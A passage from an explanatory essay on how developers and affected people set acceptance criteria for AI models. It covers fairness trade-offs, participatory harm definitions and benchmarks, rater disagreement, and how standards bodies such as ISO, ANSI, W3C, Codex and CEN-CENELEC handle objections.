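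Small groups make the problem worse. If a developer tests a model on 30 members of a minority and it makes no errors, the result shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 9.5%. The developer can truthfully report no errors while the group rightly objects that nobody has shown the model meets a 2% limit for them. The best answer is to collect more cases. Where too few exist, the sides have to choose between setting a looser limit for that group, not using the model on its members, and admitting that they are accepting an unproven risk.

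### Why groups cannot be equal on every measure

A criterion often requires a model to treat groups equally, and the Amsterdam figures showed that a model can look biased against either of two groups depending on the measure. The reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out an identity that ties the measures together. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of a group who really have the problem. Precision and recall are, as before, the share of flags that are correct and the share of real problems that the model finds. Then:

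false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

A model cannot have the same precision, recall and false positive rate in two groups with different base rates unless it makes no wrong flags or finds no problems. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 in A and 200 in B have a problem. In both groups, the model finds 80% of the problems, and 40% of its flags are correct. It therefore makes 80 correct and 120 wrong flags in A, and 160 correct and 240 wrong flags in B. The false positive rate is 13% in A (120 ÷ 900) and 30% in B (240 ÷ 800).

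A blameless member of group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a blameless member of group A, though flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups. If the developer lowered B's false positive rate to 13% and still found 80% of its problems, 60% of the flags in B would be correct, compared with 40% in A. Members of group A could then complain that the agency investigates them on weaker evidence.

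Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they argued over, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and recall were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

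*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. It considers three conditions, which are calibrated scores within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the problem, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and even coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with people does not help.

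Applying one cost ratio to everybody, with calibrated scores, means flagging everyone above the same probability, which usually produces unequal false positive rates. Equalising those rates generally means flagging members of one group at a lower probability than members of the other, which amounts to using a different cost ratio for each group. Some people would call that discrimination, while others would say that a group that is already investigated more should get more protection from wrong investigations. The arithmetic doesn't settle this disagreement, but it does rule out a criterion that demands equality on every measure, so a developer should not promise one.

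Making the model more accurate can improve matters somewhat for both sides. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that for a model whose scores are calibrated overall, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups equals a fixed "total unfairness budget". The budget is the model's average squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the problem and its share of those without. At a given level of accuracy, adjusting the model only moves unfairness from one measure to another, but raising accuracy shrinks the total. Because the total is a net figure, a gap against one group can cancel a gap in its favour, and people harmed by the first may not feel compensated by the second.

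The base rates are worth questioning before anyone treats the conflict as unavoidable. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a base rate built on arrests will exaggerate the difference between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the proofs also assume base rates stay the same once the model is in use. People may respond to the model by changing how they behave or whether they apply.

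### Objections to a single scale

Some people reject a common scale because they believe certain wrongs cannot be traded for any benefit. Someone who thinks that no public body may use nationality to choose whom to investigate will not accept the practice, however many errors it detects. Srivastava's procedure likewise bars an organisation from trading a prohibited harm for a business benefit, and from putting a monetary value on non-financial harms in order to add them to financial ones. The two sides can respect such limits by removing every option that breaks one and using the cost ratio only to compare those that remain.

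Fixed limits work best when they apply to conduct, such as a ban on using certain data. A right never to be wrongly flagged would rule out caseworkers as well as models, because both make mistakes, so anyone who asserts a limit should say whether the current process respects it. Developers and deployers may have fixed limits too. A hospital might refuse any cancer detector that misses more than one tumour in twenty, however few false alarms it raises.

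Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noted a different complaint, that the harms are too unlike each other to compare. Defenders of the scale can reply that any operating threshold trades one error against the other at some rate, whether or not anyone writes it down. This is true, but it describes what a decision does without giving anyone a reason to accept the decision.

The two sides may not need an exact figure. If a person can say only that a missed case is between 6 and 20 times as bad as a wrong flag, the lenient setting in the worked example is the better choice for them anywhere in that range. If their range is 2 to 20, the choice depends on the exact figure, so their stated values do not settle the matter.

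The scale also leaves out harms that are not errors, such as the processing of everyone's data that Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed. The calculation can include that objection if the people who hold it are willing to estimate the size of the harm. At w = 3, the strict setting in the example causes 468 fewer units of harm than using no model. If each of the 10,000 applicants considers being scored a twentieth as bad as being wrongly flagged, scoring adds 500 units of harm, and using no model becomes the better option. Leaving out a small harm to everyone favours the developer, because that harm can outweigh a large benefit to a few. An applicant who regards the scoring as a violation of rights will prefer to treat the objection as a fixed limit.

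Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. The strict setting's 372 wrong flags might fall once each on 372 people, or four times each on 93 people who apply often and have unusual circumstances that the model tends to flag. The total is the same, but someone who kept their tenancy through the first investigation may lose it after the fourth. A separate cap on wrongful investigations per person, or on their rate in the worst-affected group, would address this, though it may rule out the setting with the lowest total harm. Concentrated harm can also be a reason to flag. A cancer detector's false alarms spread worry and extra appointments over many patients, while the harm from each missed tumour falls entirely on one patient.

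## Drawing up the affected people's criteria

Affected people usually start with a complaint rather than a criterion. No test can confirm or refute a complaint like "the system treats us like criminals", so a developer can note it and carry on with its own rule. To compare the two sides, somebody first has to turn the complaint into a rule with the same four parts as the developer's.

Suppose benefit claimants make this complaint about the flagging model. When a facilitator asks what happened to them, most describe a payment that stopped while an investigator checked papers that were in order. Their criterion might then look like this (both columns are invented):

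| | Developer | Claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | A wrong flag | A payment more than 14 days late, for someone whose application was in order |
| Measure | Share of blameless applicants flagged | Share of blameless applicants paid late |
| Test | 10,000 of last year's applications | A trial that follows 1,000 blameless applicants until the agency pays them |
| Acceptance threshold | 2% | 2% |

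If the developer has to prove at 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the model passes with at most 12 late payments among the 1,000. The claimants have kept the developer's 2% limit but applied it to late payments. Their test also depends partly on how fast the agency's investigators work, so the agency could pass it by speeding up investigations without changing the model.

### Choosing who speaks

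A few claimants have to speak for the rest, and who is chosen can decide the result. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers, advises companies to recruit people who will probably be affected by a product but won't use it, as well as people who openly criticise the company. It also advises companies to publish their criteria for choosing participants and let others object to omissions.

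Stand-ins are quicker to find, but they can be a poor guide. Surveys by Dong and colleagues showed that non-claimants overestimate how willing claimants are to let AI decide. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before, knew a current claimant or expected to claim soon were not detectably more accurate. An agency therefore can't assume that a caseworker who was once on benefits can answer for current claimants.

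In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) used stand-ins for affected people in a method they call participatory. To identify the harms biased AI might do in medical diagnosis and hiring, they gave short scenarios to ChatGPT and to 251 students at two European universities, most of them aged 18 to 25 and studying technical subjects. Each scenario put the reader in the position of, say, a patient or a job applicant. Readers chose up to two harms from a list, and the method generally kept those that at least half of them had chosen. So far, the method has mostly recorded what computing students imagine patients would mind, although students also fall ill and apply for jobs, and the method might work well with patients as the readers.

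### Wikipedia editors choose a threshold

Once the right people are involved, they need to see what they would give up with each choice. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, tried an early way of showing this with ORES, a model that scores each Wikipedia edit between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. Moderators review the edits that score above a threshold, which Wikipedia's administrators usually choose. A low threshold catches most vandalism but also flags more good edits, which gives moderators more work and may put off newcomers.

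The toolkit has three instruments. With the Authoring Tool, each participant moves the threshold, sees how the error rates change for newcomers, anonymous editors and experienced editors, then picks a setting and writes down the reasons. The Comparison Table shows the participants' choices side by side, with the effects of each choice on the different groups. The Deliberation Protocol is a plan for a meeting in which participants hear how the model works, discuss what a good outcome would be and which setting comes closest to it, and then write a list of principles and a joint proposal. If they can't agree, they may propose up to three settings.

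Shen and colleagues held four online workshops of two to three hours, two with editors of the English Wikipedia and two with editors of the Dutch Wikipedia. Fifteen editors took part, and 14 answered surveys before and after. On average, they rated their understanding of ORES at 5.36 out of 10 beforehand and 7.64 afterwards. The number who put overall accuracy first fell from 9 to 5. Spending an afternoon on a subject may well make people feel that they understand it better, and nobody tested whether the editors' understanding had improved. The researchers draw no statistical inference from such a small sample.

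In the discussions, one English editor wanted few flags because he moderates only occasionally, while another wanted many because she checks each edit herself. She still recommended fewer flags for new moderators, who might feel swamped. A Dutch editor suggested adding an orange light between the red and the green, which would mean two thresholds instead of one. Only two of the four groups agreed on a setting. Some Dutch editors also raised a question of authority by asking whether they needed ORES at all, since volunteers already check every anonymous edit by hand.

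The participants were users and insiders, among them moderators, administrators and a developer. Everyone who stated their experience had at least six months. Wrongly flagged newcomers have the most reason to give up on Wikipedia, but they were represented only by an error rate on the screen. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and some people who signed up dropped out because of work, family or the length of the session. One participant had to buy phone credit midway to stay connected. Several struggled with the term "false positive" until a colleague compared it to a wrong Covid test. These obstacles are small for experienced editors but would be larger for benefit claimants.

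### Asking people for a number

A workshop can't show how many people share a view, and a survey that asks "What false positive rate would you accept?" will confuse most people. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, found an easier question. They asked 1,550 Finnish adults to imagine software that screens 200 passengers for criminals and terrorists. Each person read that a specific number of the flags, from 1 to 30, were false alarms. Respondents then chose between catching more criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers, even if that meant fewer alerts.

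Each answer puts a limit on one person's threshold. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose security would accept more than 10, while someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. The researchers used all the answers to estimate that Finns would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers.

An agency could use the same method to find claimants' thresholds, much as device makers survey patients about risks. But the high figures call for caution. No respondent saw more than 30 false alarms, so the air estimate is near the top of what the survey could measure. The scenario also left out the criminals whom the software missed, so the answers do not show how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Only 2.1% of respondents, about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that suffers discrimination in Finland, so those with the most reason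 to expect a wrongful stop barely affect the average. Wernick and colleagues also wonder whether people can properly weigh someone else's loss of privacy.

### Writing harm definitions and tests

People have to define what counts as a failure before they can set a limit on failures. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled people to define harmful chatbot answers. One model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another kind of failure is giving a full list of outdoor dangers to someone who asks for it but is afraid to leave the house. Safety tests for slurs and threats would pass both answers.

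More than 100 disabled people described such failures in five one-hour online workshops. Disabled contributors and specialists in provoking model failures then sorted the failures into 12 categories, including pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters). The disabled contributors could in effect veto any category they did not recognise as a real harm. The team wrote 175 prompts, 81 ordinary questions and 94 meant to provoke harm, and put them to three models. Four raters with experience of disability shared the 525 answers so that two judged each one.

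The two raters disagreed on 143 answers, or 27%. Under the team's rule, a fifth rater decided these cases. That person knew how to test models but had no lived experience of disability, and called 57 of the disputed answers harmful and 86 safe. The models' overall harm rate was 23.6%. It would have been 40% if one rater's objection had been enough to count an answer as harmful, and about 13% if both raters had to object. With an acceptance threshold of 25%, for example, the models would fail under the one-objection rule but pass under the other two.

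Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater noticed fewer of the subtle harms than raters whose own disability matched the category. The raters agreed fairly well on physical harm and stereotyping, but their agreement on pity was hardly better than chance. Reporting the contested categories separately would keep them from obscuring the results for the clear ones.

The team recruited its workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, which probably left out most disabled people without a job. The team works for Microsoft and acknowledges that a company may prefer to define harms in ways it can easily fix.

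In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) show in more detail how opinions become a test. They worked with 27 people: 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. In hour-long workshops, a facilitator showed or described images of two objects that matter to the group, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat. Participants said whether each image could represent the object to the public, explained why, and listed the features that mattered most.

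The researchers turned the points of agreement into 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria per object, and an image passes only if it meets all of them. A guide cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, without a curved handle, and it must not look like a wooden walking stick. The blind participants explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so an image that confuses the two misrepresents blind people. Pass-or-fail results under these criteria matched the majority view on more than 80% of the workshop images, though the researchers had used those same views to write the criteria.

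The researchers then had five image models draw 50 new pictures of each object. Forty percent of the guide cane pictures passed, compared with 8% to 18% for four of the other objects and none for the racing boats. When GPT-4o applied the same criteria, it passed 17% of the boat pictures. It could tell whether a cane was white 98% of the time, but it agreed with the human judge on whether the braille was valid only 39% of the time. A developer should therefore compare a model's judgements with a human's on each criterion before automating a community's test.

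Some of the criteria express a preference rather than a fact. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and blind participants wanted images to show the braille one. A developer could not have learned this preference from a photograph. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write criteria from scratch, and its criteria required the device to have a screen.

Both projects define harms and test for them, but neither sets the number of failures a model may have and still pass. A community that adopts one of these tests still has to choose an acceptance threshold.

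### What a majority vote hides

Most safety tests need one label for each answer or image. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the share of outputs that pass or fail. When raters disagree, a majority vote usually decides the label. Suppose an image insults a group that makes up 15% of the raters, and everyone in that group calls it harmful but nobody else does. A panel of five raters drawn at random would vote it harmful about 3% of the time. Hiring more raters makes this worse, because a panel of 25 would almost never vote it harmful.

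Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, looked for real cases of this. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, to rate the harm in 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the group would flag and the rest would pass. Among the 450 images chosen to test for bias, they found between 24 and 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters.

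That is about 6% of the bias images, which probably overstates the usual figure because the researchers deliberately picked images that earlier raters had disagreed on. The average differences were also modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. But a 6% gap is three times the 2% threshold in the benefits example, so it could easily change a verdict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found that most demographic groups follow rules that mark some items as unsafe when the majority calls them safe.

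The wording of the question also affects the ratings. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the gaps between groups narrowed when raters judged harm to other people instead of to themselves. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that the difference between these two judgements varies by group, perhaps because raters have different "others" in mind. A test should therefore specify whose harm the raters are judging.

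The same data are evidence against treating any group as a bloc. Black raters agreed with one another only 12% more than with everyone else, and East Asian raters agreed with one another slightly less than with outsiders. Johnson and colleagues found that their participants split on 33% of the workshop images. The researchers left out contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may carry red reflective tape, and warn that this can favour the dominant view within a community. A single spokesperson can therefore hide a minority's view, just as a majority vote can. Publishing each group's result and the points that divided its members avoids both problems, as long as each group has enough raters for a reliable figure.

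### Consultation that changes nothing

A community can do all of this work and still have only an advisory role, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. The Wikipedia groups chose thresholds, but Shen and colleagues left putting them into use to future work. DisaBench's contributors could veto a category of harm, which gave them control over the definition, but they could not veto the release of a model. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation, in which participants had no power to shape or own the results, and warn that participants may see no improvement in the models.

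Partnership on AI advises companies to decide what participants can change and to tell them before they begin. For a pass-fail criterion, the developer could state which of the four parts participants will set, which they will only advise on, and who decides if they and the developer disagree. Some people will then decline to take part, which is better than finding out afterwards that the threshold was never open to change.

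Unpaid meetings leave out people who are short of money, who are often short of time as well. Partnership on AI tells companies to budget for pay, travel, childcare and translation. Payments vary widely. Shen and colleagues offered a $30 gift card for up to three hours. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees, less than £5, in India. Lower prices in India explain only part of that gap.

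Consulting everyone whom a general-purpose model affects is harder still. Johnson and colleagues needed 27 people to cover two objects in each of three communities. At that rate, 1,000 communities would take 9,000 people and yield tests for only 2,000 objects, and someone would have to keep those tests up to date. The researchers accept that their method can't reach that scale. They suggest having a language model draft the criteria, asking a few community members to check the draft, and holding workshops only where they find it badly wrong. This would have worked for the Kasavu saree from Kerala, where the model's draft largely matched the community's, and community members would have caught the bad draft for the braille notetaker. But people correcting a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

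### The developers' reply

Developers can answer, often correctly, that the people who turn up are those with a grievance and may not speak for those who benefit. Someone whose rent money stopped during an investigation knows that it stopped, but someone paid a week sooner because of the model probably doesn't know that, and has no reason to come to a meeting. Nobody could have invited the Amsterdam residents whom Smart Check might have spared from debt collection, because nobody knew who they were. Wikipedia's readers, who gain the most from the removal of vandalism, were not represented as readers at the workshops either.

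But the developer did not choose its staff to represent the beneficiaries, and it may misjudge what they want. In their third experiment, Dong and colleagues had 402 Americans, half of them welfare claimants, choose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and in wrongful rejections. Claimants and non-claimants cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones who wait for the money. Claimants would still accept some wrongful rejections in exchange for speed, but a developer would be wrong to assume that they would accept as many as the general public.

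How much the reply matters depends on which part of the criterion it is aimed at. Twelve claimants are enough to show that late payments do harm that the developer has not counted, and a test of how often payments are late gives the same result whoever asked for it. But an acceptance threshold decides how much risk everyone bears for everyone else's benefit, and twelve volunteers cannot settle that for thousands of applicants. A developer that doubts the threshold they chose can put the same question to a random sample of all the applicants the model scores, including those it never flags.

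## Answering objections in standards bodies

Once the developer and the claimants have each written a criterion, each side will object to the other's, and somebody has to answer those objections. Standards bodies have detailed rules for this. In these organisations, many of them private, companies, public agencies and other groups agree on technical rules for things like plugs, food and web pages. Members often want incompatible things, but most standards are voluntary, so members who are simply outvoted may ignore the result.

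### Consensus at ISO and the IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards. Their members are national bodies, one per country. Their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a lone objector cannot block a standard, but a majority is not supposed to override a large group that still objects after hearing the reply.

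Suppose an ISO draft contained the benefits developer's rule that a model may wrongly flag no more than 2% of blameless applicants, and a claimants' group objected that the draft ignores late payments. The group would normally have to persuade its national body, or an organisation with liaison status, to raise the objection. Under ISO's procedural rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, the committee's leaders would then judge whether an important part of the concerned interests shares the objection and is maintaining it. If not, they would record the objection and proceed. If so, they would have to try in good faith to resolve it, but they would not have to succeed, and the objectors would have no veto.

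The leaders have a lot of discretion because they also decide which interests are "concerned". Claimants are an important part of the people a benefits model affects, but they may have one representative in a room of forty. A chair who considers only the people present could conclude that hardly anyone objects.

National bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters are 30 participating members, a result of 22 to 8 fails because 27% are against, while 23 to 7 passes. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against the draft that lack technical reasons. A country that opposes the 2% limit because its public finds the rate unfair would therefore have to turn that view into a technical proposal, such as a limit of 1% or an added measure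 of delay.

If the committee makes technical changes, the members vote again on the final text under the same rule. A national body that loses can appeal to the level above the committee and eventually to the organisation's governing board. The national body may argue that the committee broke the rules or that the decision is bad for trade, safety, health or the environment.

### Written replies and published reasons

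The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organisations to write standards, and approves their work as American National Standards if they follow its Essential Requirements. One requirement is balance among voting members, who each belong to an interest category such as producers, users or general interest. By ANSI's usual test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats in a group working on a safety standard, or a majority in a group working on any other standard.

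People can object to a draft standard without a seat on the committee. ANSI announces each draft for public comment, and the organisation writing the standard must try to resolve every relevant objection, then tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If the objection remains unresolved, the organisation must also explain how to appeal, and it must report the objection to the voting members, who may change their votes. The claimants' point about late payments would then reach the voting members even if the drafters had rejected it. Appeals concern procedure, so a panel could find that nobody answered the claimants properly, but it would not decide whether 2% is the right limit.

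At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, anyone who disagrees with a decision can register a formal objection and get a ruling on its substance. The rules ask the objector to give technical arguments and propose changes that would resolve the objection. Staff look for a compromise. If they fail, a council drawn from the consortium's two elected boards and its chief executive upholds or overrules the objection and explains why. Member organisations can force a vote on the council's decision if enough of them ask for one.

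| | Who may object | Who must reply | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies and the experts they send; others through them | The committee's leaders | The finished standard, usually for a price, but not the committee's replies |
| ANSI | Anyone the standard directly and materially affects | The organisation writing the standard, in writing and with reasons | Notices of drafts and approvals; the reply itself goes to the objector |
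| W3C | Any individual, member or not | Staff, then the council | Objections to public documents, and the council's report with its reasons |

A developer could adopt ANSI's practice of answering objections in writing without joining a standards body. It would have to answer each distinct objection before the launch decision and show the unresolved ones to whoever approves the launch. It could also ask objectors to propose a change, as the W3C does, which would help separate people who want a different threshold from people who don't want the model at all.

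Giving reasons for a decision does not always persuade the losing side. In 2017 the W3C was about to approve Encrypted Media Extensions, a way for browsers to play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and W3C member, objected. It wanted companies to promise first not to sue people who bypassed the protection for lawful purposes, such as finding security holes or adapting videos for disabled viewers. Tim Berners-Lee, who then decided such objections as director, overruled the group. It forced the first appeal vote in the W3C's history and lost by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. It resigned from the consortium the day the standard came out. In 2023 the W3C gave the director's role in such cases to the W3C Council.

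### A residue limit that passed by two votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body that sets international food standards, spent years arguing about ractopamine. Farmers feed this drug to pigs and cattle to make their meat leaner, and traces remain in the meat. The United States and other exporters wanted Codex to set a residue limit below which meat would count as safe. The European Union, China and Russia did not allow the drug and opposed any limit above zero.

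The scientific committee that advises Codex had based its safe daily dose on an experiment with six healthy men. The highest dose that had no effect on their hearts was about 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The committee divided this by 50, to allow for the small study and for more sensitive people, and rounded down to 1 microgram. It then proposed residue limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and fat, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Counting only the drug itself, not its breakdown products, a person weighing 60 kilograms would reach the daily dose by eating 6 kilograms of muscle or about 670 grams of kidney at the limit. China, where people eat more offal, had asked for more attention to organs such as lungs.

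The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, had concluded in 2009 that six volunteers were too few to set a safe dose, especially since one had dropped out with heart symptoms. The two sides therefore disagreed about the test as well as the acceptance threshold. Many Europeans also objected to giving healthy animals drugs to change their growth, an objection that no residue limit would have resolved.

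Codex tries to decide by consensus, but its rules allow a simple majority vote when members cannot agree. In July 2012 its members adopted the limits in a secret ballot by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. If two supporters had voted the other way, the limits would have failed. They would also have failed under ISO's rule, since almost half the votes were against them.

The vote had some effect. Under World Trade Organization rules, Codex limits are a benchmark, so a country with a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically. Taiwan, which is not a Codex member, adopted the limit of 10 micrograms for beef within weeks and allowed pork containing ractopamine from 2021. But the largest opponents did not change their rules. The EU kept its ban, Russia stopped buying American beef, pork and turkey in February 2013 over ractopamine, and China began to demand proof that American pork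 was free of it. In 2019 China suspended all Canadian meat imports for several months after its inspectors reported ractopamine in a shipment of pork with forged certificates, although the two countries were also in a wider diplomatic dispute.

Large American producers then moved towards the losing side's threshold. In 2019 JBS USA and then Tyson told their pork suppliers to stop using the drug, mainly so that the companies could sell to China. The countries that lost the vote had this influence because they could refuse to buy the meat. Benefit claimants cannot refuse an agency's model, so they remain subject to a threshold even when they are outvoted on it. In their case, a narrow vote is therefore weaker evidence that the dispute is settled, even though the result might look more stable.

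### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU is now using standards bodies for questions much like those in the benefits example. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI. These are European technical standards, and products that follow them are presumed to comply with the law once the Commission cites the standards in the EU's Official Journal. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

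CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources. In *Bias baked in*, it counted 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%.

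The count is incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It also relies on experts mentioning the committee online. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect this to bias the count, but consultants looking for clients may advertise their membership more than civil servants do. The Commission later cited a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

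Much of the gap could come from who counts as "independent". Academics, think tanks and civil society make up 25% of the campaigners' 143 names. If the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the share would rise to 42%, and the 29 people outside the four published categories could push it past half. Neither figure reliably measures influence. But in January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of participants, which supports their general picture at that time.

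The experts draft the standards, but national delegations vote on them. Each national body forms its position in its own committee, and a multinational can join that committee in every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that only two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society, and that industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch one. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses are each represented by one EU-funded organisation that has the right to take part but cannot vote.

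The Commission argues that turning law into technical tests takes people who know how to build the systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would have excluded any company that sells AI. This is a good argument for including developers, but it does not explain why they should outnumber everyone else. ANSI's rules include producers but limit their share. By the campaigners' count, companies made up 38% of the experts, which would exceed ANSI's one-third limit if they were a single category voting on a safety standard.

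Civil society has had some success without votes. Some participants wanted to base the European standard on quality management on an international one, ISO/IEC 42001. Others objected that the international standard treated risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. One expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance rights against profit. The objectors won this dispute over how to define harm. The committee decided to compare the two texts line by line and depart from the international one where necessary, and the Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The argument delayed work on the standard by more than a year.

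### Skipping the last vote

By autumn 2025 the committee had missed deadlines in April and August. CEN and CENELEC normally put a finished draft out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and their members then hold a formal vote. In mid-October the two organisations' technical boards shortened this procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft, and the public enquiry would go ahead. If the enquiry result was positive, the members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

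The last change matters most to an objector. Suppose the claimants comment during the enquiry that a draft ignores delayed payments. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, it becomes a standard without an answer to that comment, even if everyone agrees that the comment is right. Once the Commission cites the standard, developers can rely on it until a new version replaces it. The committee promised to start the next version immediately after publication, but the announcement gives no date for finishing it. Under ANSI's rules, the claimants would get a written reply before the standard took effect.

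CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. It had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and it pointed out that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standards work. Delay also hurts affected people. Lawmakers cited the missing standards when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a committee that answered every comment perfectly could leave applicants without legal protection for longer. A compromise would have been to fix the clear errors found in the enquiry, leave only the contested points for the next version, and set a date for that version.

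The plan was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the first one, EN 18286 on quality management, in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. A week later, the European Parliament still listed the others as under development, so the full set that was supposed to justify the shortcut was not yet available.

EN 18286 covers how a company that provides AI organises and checks its work. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so it is unlikely to contain an error limit for benefits models. Organisations without a national vote could still comment on the draft. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith counted 17 with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

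The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which can make it harder to enforce an outcome. A developer could follow every required step for finding and reducing bias and still have a biased model. Claimants who want a limit on the rate of late payments might therefore gain little from winning the argument about the process.

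### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, along with the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests. The complaint relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public is entitled to read them.

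In a written reply to the campaigners in January 2025, the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility for the content of standards written by private bodies and for how those bodies drew them up. It said it could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, the Commission acknowledged a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it could not interfere in the technical content as long as a standard met the legal requirements.

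The Commission could point to real checks. It writes the request that a standard must satisfy, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress, including how they have involved stakeholders. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The final review checklist requires, among other things, reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The EU also pays the four stakeholder organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds, with average annual grants ranging from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses.

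On secrecy, the Commission argued that a draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts, minutes or expert contributions. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which make money from standards. The legal point may be correct, but it means affected people get access only when the standard takes legal effect, and by then it is much harder to change. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

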